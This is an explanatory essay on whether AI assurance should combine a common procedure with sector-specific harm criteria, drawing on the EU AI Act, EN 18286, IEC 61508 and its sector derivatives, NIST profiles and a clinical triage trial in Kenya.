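# Common Procedures and Sector-Specific Harm Criteria in AI Evaluation and Assurance

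## Procedure, harm criteria and the levels between them

AI evaluation assesses how far an AI system meets stated criteria. Hospitals, employers, banks and shops now use AI on patients, applicants and customers, and evaluators have to decide how much of the evaluation should be the same in every sector. One widely held view is that sectors should share a common procedure but each write its own harm criteria. The procedure is the set of steps an organisation must take whatever the result: documentation, testing, review, monitoring and hearing complaints. Harm criteria state which outcomes count as harm in a setting and how much of each is tolerable.

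Much evaluation tests a model in isolation. A developer gives a language model a fixed set of questions and compares its score with those of other models. This is useful to people who build models, but *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that it offers limited help to people deciding whether to use one. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe software that estimates when equipment will fail. The risk comes from how operators read the estimate, how false alarms affect their trust, and how maintenance schedules change in response. An evaluation of a deployed system must therefore cover the model within its operating context, meaning the users, task, organisation, data and surroundings.

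A trial in Kenya illustrates how far the two kinds of evaluation can diverge. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model built into the patient record. Expert reviewers assessed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied the model's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. The trial could not rule out a modest benefit, and clinicians who had the model wrote better notes. Testing only the model would have produced the 92% rating but none of the findings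 about clinicians or patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness in 28 deployments across education, healthcare, software engineering and law.

Assurance, a term from accountancy, is the work of giving others justified confidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, through tests, documents and review. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Communicating is mostly what separates assurance from ordinary testing, because people outside the team have to be able to rely on the result. Whether the firm that built the system or an outside auditor does the work, readers of the report need to know what the tester did and what a pass means. The tester therefore needs a standard, which is an agreed and written way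 of doing something. The UK government regards work done without standards as advice rather than assurance.

### The four levels

A regime for checking AI can be uniform or varied across sectors at four levels. The top level is the procedure. The second is the test method and form of evidence, which cover what to measure, on which data, and how to report it. The third is the categories of harm, such as injury, discrimination or financial loss. The fourth is the thresholds, the measured values that separate a pass from a fail.

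The UK government sorts standards into types that roughly match this, and illustrates them with a bias audit, which checks a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. A process standard covers how the organisation governs its work. A test-method standard covers how the auditor measures bias. A standard on terms defines "bias" and "fairness" in that context, which comes close to naming the harm. A performance standard has to cover how much bias, if any, is acceptable.

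Harm criteria, as defined above, take up the bottom two levels. The slogan "uniform process, varied substance" therefore settles the top level and the bottom two but leaves the test method in dispute. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to treat the test method as a technical matter that belongs with the procedure. Its example is a skin cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy". Suppose that 2 moles in 1,000 are melanomas. A program that always answers "benign" is right about 998 of them, so its accuracy (correct answers divided by all answers) is 99.8%, but its recall (the share of melanomas that it finds) is zero.

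Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, so whoever picks that metric makes a judgement about harm, perhaps without noticing. A developer could instead penalise missed cancers more heavily, but someone has to choose how much more, and any choice assumes that a patient's death and a clinic's workload can be measured on one scale. In both cases, the test method already contains some of the harm criteria.

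People who favour a common procedure differ on which parts of an assessment should be common and which should depend on the sector. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue first published in German in 2021, gives assessors a single procedure but lets the quality criteria depend on the application. It notes that software that analyses job applications needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies.

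Bisconti and Galisai split the test-method level between cross-sector standards and sector profiles. The cross-sector standard, often called a horizontal standard, sets process duties, families of test methods and the structure of the evidence. A sector profile then adds one industry's metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. Profiles for clinical triage and rail could both use the same family of robustness tests, which check whether performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, but require quite different results. A good part of the scheme's appeal is that laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

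*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) draws the line higher, keeping principles and terminology common but letting the choice of tests and metrics vary as well. It compares two neural networks that read medical images. Researchers tested the first, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, with six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes to an image intended to cause a wrong answer. Researchers trained the second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. The comparison shows what two research teams chose to test and does not prove that each tool needed only that test. But it poses a problem for dividing the work by sector, because the tests differed even though both tools belong to healthcare.

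The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, names the same broad categories of harm for every sector (harm to health, safety or fundamental rights) and requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. The provider, the organisation that builds or sells the system, selects the metrics and has to justify them in its technical documentation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy to leave those choices with the provider too. In the EU, then, these choices vary by company rather than by sector. The UK government took nearly the reverse of the usual approach. It set five outcomes centrally, including safety, fairness and the chance to contest a decision, and asked each existing regulator to work out how organisations in its sector should achieve them.

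### Three systems at four levels

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that people can put to many uses its maker did not specify. The same model might power a clinical triage aid that sorts patients by urgency, a tool that screens job applicants, and a chatbot that answers a retailer's customers. The entries below are illustrative.

| Level | Triage aid | Applicant screening tool | Retail chatbot |
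|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | State the purpose, list hazards, test, document, log, monitor, hear complaints | Same steps | Same steps, with lighter records |
| Test method and evidence | Compare urgency ratings with clinicians' ratings, then observe use in clinics | Compare outcomes across groups of applicants | Run ordinary and hostile conversations, then sample the logs |
| Categories of harm | Delayed care for the very ill; crowding | Unfair rejection | Wrong information that costs the customer money; a customer unaware of talking to a machine |
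| Thresholds | Highest tolerable rate for each kind of sorting error | Largest tolerable gap between groups | Highest tolerable rate of wrong answers |

The top row barely changes, though the depth of the work does. Bisconti and Galisai note that a logging policy adequate for a retail chatbot would not support a forensic audit of a police system. The methods in the second row are similar, since each compares outputs with a reference, and an evaluator could report them all on the same template. However, the reference differs. Clinicians can supply one for triage, but for hiring there is often no right answer, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

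Harm categories differ more than they first appear to. Triage has two main errors. Undertriage rates a patient as less urgent than they are and can lead to preventable deterioration or death. Overtriage rates a patient as more urgent than they are, and *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* describes how the resulting crowding harms other patients. The triage and hiring entries fit common categories, such as "health" and "fundamental rights", only at a high level of abstraction. A tester cannot tell from "fundamental rights" what to count, and a customer's lost refund fits neither heading well.

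Thresholds vary most. For triage, *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set its limits before the analysis: under 5% for undertriage of urgent cases, under 15% for undertriage of non-urgent ones, and under 30% for overtriage. It found no authoritative consensus on acceptable error for remote advice to adults, so it drew partly on guidance for trauma care, a related but different task. Measured rates are also hard to compare. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2% in the studies that *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed, and the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition of the error rather than a better tool. Retail and recruitment probably lack ready-made thresholds too, since even medicine, which has long measured outcomes, has to borrow them.

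### Who writes standards, and what gives them legal force

Committees of experts write technical standards by consensus, internationally at ISO and IEC and in Europe mainly at CEN and CENELEC. The joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI draws on more than 1,000 experts in five working groups and the national standards bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The committee's work on robustness, which Tamponi and colleagues examined, is mainly cross-sector.

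Most standards are voluntary and have no special legal effect. The European Ombudsman traces the EU's exception to 1985, when EU product law began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy, according to its *General FAQ*. A committee drafts the text, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and adds an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the law. National standards bodies vote on the draft. The Commission then reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

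Only the citation brings the presumption of conformity, under which a provider that follows the standard is taken to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless public authorities prove otherwise. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, stresses that the request alone does not have this effect, since a standards body could in theory adopt gibberish. Providers may use other standards as evidence, but they then have to argue the connection to the law themselves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that by late October 2026 one of the requested standards had been published, EN 18286 on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

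This legal effect makes the line between procedure and harm criteria more important. If Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right about the accuracy standard, a provider could gain the presumption by choosing and justifying a threshold in the prescribed way, even though no outside body has specified what the threshold should be.

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended for a listed sensitive use, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. It also classes AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law already requires an outside assessment of that product, as it does for MRI scanners. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for products.

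Providers of high-risk systems can usually assess their own systems. For some systems they need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised under EU law to assess products before sale. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor performance.

EU law applies the full procedure to all high-risk systems and only to them, so the three example systems do not all face the same procedure. A triage aid that counts as a medical device would probably be high-risk by the product route. According to draft Commission guidelines summarised by Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a screening tool may be high-risk when it materially influences hiring, even if a person makes the final decision. The retail chatbot would normally be exempt from nearly all of the procedure. Its main duty is disclosure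 to customers, and Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that this duty would apply from August 2026 despite the delay to the high-risk rules.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of a common procedure hold that every organisation should take the same steps, while each sector should write its own harm criteria. Supporters of sector regimes hold that each sector should set both, because the right steps depend on the setting as much as the right criteria do. Supporters of universal criteria hold that some harms should count, and some limits on them should apply, wherever a system runs.

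This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on questions of fact. One is whether a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) remains convincing when someone reuses its form in another domain. Another is whether test results and harm categories also apply across domains; the more they do, the stronger the argument for universal criteria. It also matters whether compulsory documentation and review find problems and reduce harm, because a common procedure that mostly generates paperwork has little value. A further question is whether the same form of recourse, the means by which an affected person can learn of, contest and correct a decision, works in different sectors. A procedure that works for a rejected applicant may be useless to a patient whom a triage aid has sent home. Finally, a common procedure with sector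 criteria needs sector bodies that can write adequate criteria, and the borrowed triage limits give some reason to doubt that they can.

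## The case for a common procedure with criteria set by each sector

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set a pass mark that suits every sector. A miss rate that a content moderation team can accept would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They therefore want the cross-sector standard to contain "hooks", defined places where a sector profile inserts its own targets and acceptance criteria.

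Their main example is a set of robustness tests that clinical and rail profiles could share. These tests would cover how a model performs on unfamiliar data, how it fails under stress, and how well calibrated it is (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time). A clinical profile for triage would then set a minimum sensitivity, the share of urgent patients that the tool flags, and a minimum specificity, the share of non-urgent patients that it correctly leaves alone. It would also state how common urgent cases are in the population where those figures must hold, and require calibration to hold across specified demographic groups. A rail profile for an obstacle-detection camera might instead specify the distance at which the camera must detect a person in darkness and heavy rain.

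The conditions matter as much as the thresholds. Suppose a triage tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. If 20% of patients are urgent cases, about 70% of the tool's alarms are correct. If only 1% are urgent, about 9% are correct, and nurses may well start to ignore the alarms. A laboratory can measure sensitivity and specificity, but only someone who knows the clinic can tell how common urgent cases will be there.

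The common layer would also have technical content. AI models can give different outputs for the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai define a reproducible test as one whose measured properties stay stable under controlled variation. A laboratory would fix the random seeds and software versions for a baseline, vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use, and report the spread of results across runs and hardware. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, the standard could require a staged release, with limited exposure at first and monitoring for early signs of harm. This gives a sector without criteria a procedure to follow while it writes them, but people would start using the system before anyone has decided how much harm is too much.

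Under this scheme, a provider must show that it followed the general methods and met the sector's targets. Notified bodies and public authorities would need to understand both layers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector authority and a digital authority may each assume the other is responsible for a particular control.

### The arguments and their assumptions

The argument from tolerance is that sectors need different criteria because acceptable error depends on what an error does to people. But tolerance often varies within a sector too. A hospital that uses AI both to triage patients and to schedule cleaners can accept far more error in the schedule. Bisconti and Galisai partly allow for this by proposing profiles for "classes of use" as well as for whole sectors. Narrower profiles would fit better, but there would be many more of them to write and maintain.

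Supporters also argue that clinicians and rail engineers know which failures matter in their work, and that a profile can build on the assessments and standards they already have. Bisconti and Galisai would align the clinical profile with existing health technology assessment, and a profile for automated driving with existing standards for functional safety and roadworthiness. The common layer would spare each sector from working out the statistics of AI testing alone. The argument holds only if a sector has a body that can agree on criteria, and if what its members know about older technology still applies to machine learning models. Many of the relevant experts also work for the companies that would have to meet the criteria.

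The argument from comparability is that a common procedure helps the people who review the evidence. If every provider's file has the same index, the same table linking evidence to legal provisions and the same log of changes, an assessor can find things without the provider's help. Bisconti and Galisai expect this to shorten assessments and make assessors more consistent. They cite a Commission evaluation of EU product law but give no measurements from AI assessments. The time saved would probably be greatest for a company that sells one model into several sectors. A shared format makes it easy to see what is missing from a file, but does not by itself make results comparable. A reviewer can learn little from comparing a robustness score of 97% in one file with 94% in another unless the two laboratories used similar data and conditions.

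Tolerance and expertise are reasons for sector criteria, but they are also compatible with each sector running its own regime. The separate case for a common procedure rests mostly on comparability and cost. Those benefits shrink if every sector rewrites the shared part, which standards bodies have some experience of preventing. CEN's *Additional requirements to EN ISO 9001* sets rules for committees that want a sector version of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A committee must identify and justify the need, decide whether it is writing guidance or supplementary requirements, and justify any such requirements within the standard.

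### Why regulate planning

Research on regulation offers a more general rationale. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), point out that a regulator can intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity. Technology-based regulation specifies the equipment or methods firms must use. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets firms decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires firms to study their own risks, plan how to control them and, in many versions, carry out the plan.

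They argue that the best choice among these depends on how much firms differ and how easily the regulator can measure outputs. The regulator can find a good technology and require it everywhere if firms are alike, or set a limit and check compliance if outputs are easy to measure. Management-based regulation is most attractive when firms differ a lot and their outputs are hard to measure, because each firm knows its own operations far better than the regulator does. In food safety, one of their main examples, inspectors cannot test every item, so a company must identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits there, monitor them and keep records.

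AI seems suited to procedural requirements because providers and deployers differ widely and many of the outcomes are hard to observe. A regulator would struggle to enforce a limit on wrongful rejections of job applicants, for example, but it can require the employer to report how it checked for unfair rejections and what it did about any it found. Whether such requirements reduce harm is a separate, empirical question.

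The theory gives less support to having sectors write the criteria. If firms' greater knowledge is the reason to regulate their planning, it is also a reason to let each firm choose its own metrics and limits, which is close to what the EU does for accuracy. Supporters of sector criteria therefore also need an argument about incentives. A company that saves money when its triage aid sends people home should not decide alone how many missed emergencies are tolerable. Coglianese and Lazer recognise this problem when they discuss how far a regulator should specify a plan's contents and whether it should approve and enforce the plan. The theory also implies that a sector able to measure outcomes cheaply could set limits on those outcomes and require less planning, so sectors would share less of the procedure than supporters want.

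### The engineering precedent

Safety engineers have used a layered arrangement since the late 1990s. The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety in every industry. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, such as a controller that closes a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. A handbook from the German technical publisher VDE Verlag describes the standard's first four parts as basic safety standards, which technical committees refer to when they write their own standards.

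The common procedure is a safety life cycle of 16 phases that runs from concept and hazard analysis through design, installation and validation to operation, modification and decommissioning. During the hazard analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the protective function and compare this with the risk they will tolerate. The gap determines how reliable the function has to be, which the standard expresses as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

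| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and its operator will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The protective function may then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2. IEC 61508 supplies the scale and the arithmetic, but the 5,000-year figure comes from the operator, the regulator or the industry. The standard also leaves the method for setting levels partly open. Its part on this subject, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010),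 offers several methods and lets the choice depend on the sector and the circumstances. This is very close to what Bisconti and Galisai mean by a hook.

The choice of level also determines much of the procedure for software, which matters for AI. According to a guide to the standard by itemis, a software company, engineers assess random hardware failures by probability but deal with systematic faults, such as errors in a specification or in software, through rigorous process, suitable methods and verification. A worn part fails at a rate that engineers can estimate, whereas a programming error causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore contains tables of recommended methods for each level, and for the highest levels it highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. So an organisation that decides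 it can tolerate less harm has to take different steps as well as meet a stricter target.

Committees have derived standards from IEC 61508 for several industries. These standards differ in how much of it they keep, but all of them keep its core sequence: analyse the hazards, assign each safety function a level, apply the rigour required for that level, check the result and control later changes.

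The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, stayed closest to IEC 61508. Its standard, IEC 61511, keeps the four levels and their failure targets, and one of its three parts covers how to determine the required level, according to *Standards*, a list from the Norwegian university NTNU. The main change is to the division of work. Manufacturers of new devices generally follow IEC 61508, while the companies that design and run plants follow IEC 61511, which lets them use a device's record in earlier service as evidence. The rules on reviewers also changed. IEC 61508 requires the reviewer to be more independent as the stakes rise, up to a separate organisation for SIL 4. IEC 61511 sets a minimum that varies less with the stakes, under which the assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team.

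The machinery standard, IEC 62061, dropped SIL 4 because its committee did not consider that level relevant to machines. It uses only the hourly failure rates, since a guard on a press may operate many times a day. Machine builders can also use ISO 13849, which has a different scale of five "performance levels", from a to e, so a single sector can end up with two sets of criteria.

The rail standards kept four levels, also with hourly rates, but changed the form of the evidence. EN 50129, which covers signalling, requires a safety case with a prescribed structure, which IEC 61508 does not explicitly require. EN 50716, the rail software standard, defines roles such as tester, verifier and validator and restricts which of these roles the same person may hold.

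The car industry changed the most. ISO 26262 replaced the SIL with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). Only a hazard with the worst rating on all three gets ASIL D, and improving any one rating by a step lowers the class by a step. Engineers do not have to state a tolerable accident rate. Controllability suits a car with a driver, but it would mean much less for someone who lives next to a chemical plant.

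ISO 26262 changed the procedure too. IEC 61508 assumes a setting like a plant, where engineers install a protective system and then validate it on site. A carmaker builds the same design hundreds of thousands of times, so ISO 26262 places validation before the release for production, adds requirements for production itself, and makes the carmaker and its suppliers agree in writing who does which safety work.

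IEC 61508 therefore supports the layered position, but in a looser form than "uniform process, varied substance". Committees from very different industries found the same general sequence useful, which is good evidence that a shared core is possible. But they changed the reviewers, the documents and the order of the work, because the organisations that had to do the work differed. Most also kept the common numerical scale, which under that slogan each sector would set for itself. Maintenance has also been a difficulty. According to EE World, the derived standards have their own editions, which may not match the current edition of IEC 61508, so a revision of the parent does not reach every sector at once.

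The analogy with AI is weakest where IEC 61508 depends on a clear definition of failure. A fuel valve either closes in time or does not, so engineers can count dangerous failures. A screening tool that treats one group of applicants slightly worse than another produces no comparable event. IEC 61508 also covers a narrower range of harms, mostly injury and environmental damage, so it can use one scale for them. An AI profile might have to cover injury, discrimination and lost money together, and no equivalent of the SIL exists for that combination. IEC 61508 also contains little direct guidance for AI developers, and its software part recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

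### EN 18286

In Europe, a common procedure for AI has come before sector-specific criteria. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act.

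A quality management system is the set of responsibilities, routines and records an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. The October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a provider to work out which legal requirements apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. Its managers must set a quality policy and assign roles. The provider also needs arrangements for staff competence, design, testing, data, suppliers and changes to the system. After release, it must monitor the system, report serious incidents and correct whatever does not conform. For example, a company that sells an applicant screening tool would have to show who approves a retrained model and how a complaint from a rejected applicant reaches the people who can fix the fault.

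The draft standard defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, observes that this definition surprises people who are unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems. It also helps explain why the standard doesn't need to distinguish between sectors. The law determines what counts as good, and the AI Act places the same management duties on every provider of a high-risk system. Many providers already have a quality system that their industry requires, such as one based on ISO 13485 for medical devices. The draft lets them build the AI requirements into that system, so the medical requirements can stay in the medical standard.

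Although the draft is a procedural standard, it sets common categories of harm, without thresholds. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, and adds that harm may be psychological, societal or economic. For risks to fundamental rights, judgements of severity must consider how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether children are at risk. A provider cannot list hazards without some idea of what counts as harm, so a common procedure probably always includes some common criteria.

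The draft also leaves some room for sector-specific criteria. To show that it meets an essential requirement, a provider may use harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or other technical solutions. In one of the draft's examples, a company that makes AI fall detectors carries out an in-depth risk assessment of that use, then adopts a solution that it developed itself or that an industry body recommended. Bisconti and Galisai want a sector profile to fill that gap, but the draft lets the company fill it alone. Smith adds that a harmonised standard must not leave arbitrary choices to the provider, such as picking from a list of controls, so the company would at least have to tie its solution to the risks it found.

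A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform only with Article 17(1) of the AI Act, which lists the elements of a quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The presumption does not cover the next sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies.

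The European Commission's request to the standards bodies refers to the essential requirements for AI systems in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Apart from that one sentence on documentation, EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with any of them. A company with an exemplary quality system could still produce a triage aid that misses too many emergencies. The standards that could let sectors set accuracy and robustness thresholds are still in development, so Europe has not yet tried the layered model where it would matter most.

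### Profiles of the NIST framework

The United States has a voluntary counterpart, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It groups the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and its risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Under the framework, each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and may draw on law, industry norms and its own priorities.

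A use-case profile applies these functions to a particular setting, according to its users' requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST's examples include hiring and fair housing. An organisation can also write profiles of its current and target practices and compare them to find what it still has to do. NIST prescribes no template, so profiles vary widely in form. Its own *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies across sectors. It covers 12 risks that generative models create or worsen, including confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions for each.

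More specialised documents followed. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, although that profile applies NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a version of the AI framework for financial services, developed with the industry and containing 230 control objectives. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water.

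The financial framework is the clearest sector adaptation among these, but it differs from what Bisconti and Galisai have in mind. Its control objectives describe what a firm should have in place, and which ones apply depends on how far the firm has adopted AI. It mainly adapts the procedure, which supporters of the layered model expect to stay the same across sectors, and it does not set a tolerable rate of wrongly refused loans.

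## The case for letting each sector set both procedure and criteria

The US Treasury adapted a general procedure when it wrote its framework for banks, and the committees working from IEC 61508 did the same. Supporters of sector regimes would expect this. A sector that has spent decades working out its own steps may gain little from a second set written for all sectors.

This view has had influence in the EU, where the AI Act added a common procedure on top of product laws that already had their own. The EU partly accepted the sectors' complaints in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

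### Duplicated work

A company that sells a triage aid as a medical device has to run a quality system, keep a file on the device's risks, prepare technical documentation and watch for problems after sale under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). The AI Act also requires all four, but the company still has to work out where the two laws' definitions and duties differ. Makers of laboratory tests are in the same position under the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR).

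Learning a second law burdens small companies most. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, wants device law to contain all the requirements. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that this would give manufacturers legal certainty and notified bodies clear criteria, while still protecting patients with robust requirements throughout a device's life.

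The second layer can also block self-assessment that sector law allows. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows the sector's harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the 2026 amendment allows this only when the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The only harmonised standard for the Act so far, EN 18286, covers almost none of them. If the remaining standards are not ready when the duties begin, a manufacturer could lose the cheaper option of self-assessment even though nothing is wrong with its product.

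EU legislators argue in the amendment's preamble that the AI Act complements product law rather than duplicating it, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model. Companies may build the AI checks into the risk and quality systems they already run. How much work this saves will depend on whether authorities and notified bodies accept a single combined file. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on the subject.

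### Requirements too broad to test

A requirement is testable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. Suppose a saw has a camera that stops the blade when a hand comes too close. A standard for saws could require the blade to stop within a stated time in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, with bare and gloved hands, in dust and in poor light. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether 999 in 1,000 is appropriate.

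In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) argues that the AI Act's breadth makes it hard to set clear and precise requirements. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and interviewed experts from the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the European standards. The Act leaves many choices about values to those standards. According to Gornet, standards bodies avoid the hard choices by keeping their texts general, and end up recycling the ethics charters instead of turning them into checks that a company can carry out. Gornet proposes standards for particular uses, with requirements that depend on the technology and the context.

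Breadth is only part of this explanation, though. Gornet also found that the AI Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused the technical specialists on the committee, who were under pressure to deliver quickly. A committee on medical AI could more easily choose which groups and errors to measure because its subject is narrower, but it would have similar trouble deciding how large a gap in accuracy between ethnic groups to tolerate.

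Sector laws are broad too. The Commission counts more than 7,000 generic groups of medical devices, and device law, like other EU product law, leaves the technical detail to standards. Moving AI requirements into device law would not make them more precise unless someone wrote standards for particular kinds of device. The sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose would provide that detail within a common procedure. Gornet's proposal concerns the content of standards, so it is a strong argument for specific criteria and test methods but a weaker one for separate procedures.

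### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. Its two sections have very different effects.

Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. High-risk AI in these products must meet both the AI Act and the sector law, and the assessment that the sector law requires must also cover the AI requirements. Section B includes the laws on aircraft, cars and trains. Manufacturers of these products must comply with the sector law, and the AI Act does little more than class the system as high-risk, let member states permit tests in real conditions, and amend the sector laws so that the Commission considers the AI requirements when it writes new rules.

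On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by a large majority in favour of moving every law in Section A to Section B (Medical Device Network, 2026). IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese institute, lists this as amendment 44 to the draft. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements for medical devices. According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* of 7 May, the Council prevailed on devices, while pressure from Germany secured an exemption for industrial AI.

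The final text moved only the Machinery Regulation, leaving 11 laws in Section A. The amendment's preamble justifies the move by the possible overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. Makers of medical devices could give the same reasons, so negotiation probably explains the different treatment of the two industries better than any principle about which sectors are ready to run their own regime.

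The concession for the laws that stayed in Section A was more limited. If a sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as a particular AI Act requirement, the Commission may limit that requirement, as long as overall protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify the systems, requirements and conditions in delegated acts, which are rules that it adopts under a power granted by a law and that Parliament or the Council can block.

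This power covers the technical requirements and most of the duties of companies that make, import or sell AI systems. It doesn't cover the duties of deployers, monitoring after sale or the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission can use it one requirement at a time, which suits the duplication argument better than a wholesale move would. For instance, device law might match the AI Act on risk management but have no equivalent rule on checking training data for bias. The Commission could then limit the first requirement and keep the second. Equivalence is difficult to judge, however, because two rules with similar wording can produce very different checks. Someone would have to compare how assessors apply them.

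The amendment made several other changes that bear on sector law:

- Fewer AI components of products will count as high-risk. A component used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that schedules a machine's energy use would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops its blade would fall within it.
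- The Commission must ask the standards bodies for documents, including harmonised standards where appropriate, that help companies comply with the AI Act and a sector law together. These should build on the harmonised standards for both laws, which makes them quite close to sector profiles.
- The Commission no longer has the power to impose a template for the plan by which a provider monitors its system after sale. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The plan itself remains compulsory.
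- The high-risk duties start later: on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027 for products. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and on slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The voluntary template lets each company, rather than each sector, choose the format of its plan. That may suit the company better, but it weakens the argument from comparability, since an assessor who reads plans from ten providers may find ten different layouts.

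The later dates also affect products sold after those dates have passed. A company that sells the first unit of a scanner model in July 2028 can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The common procedure will therefore apply to many products only when their makers redesign them.

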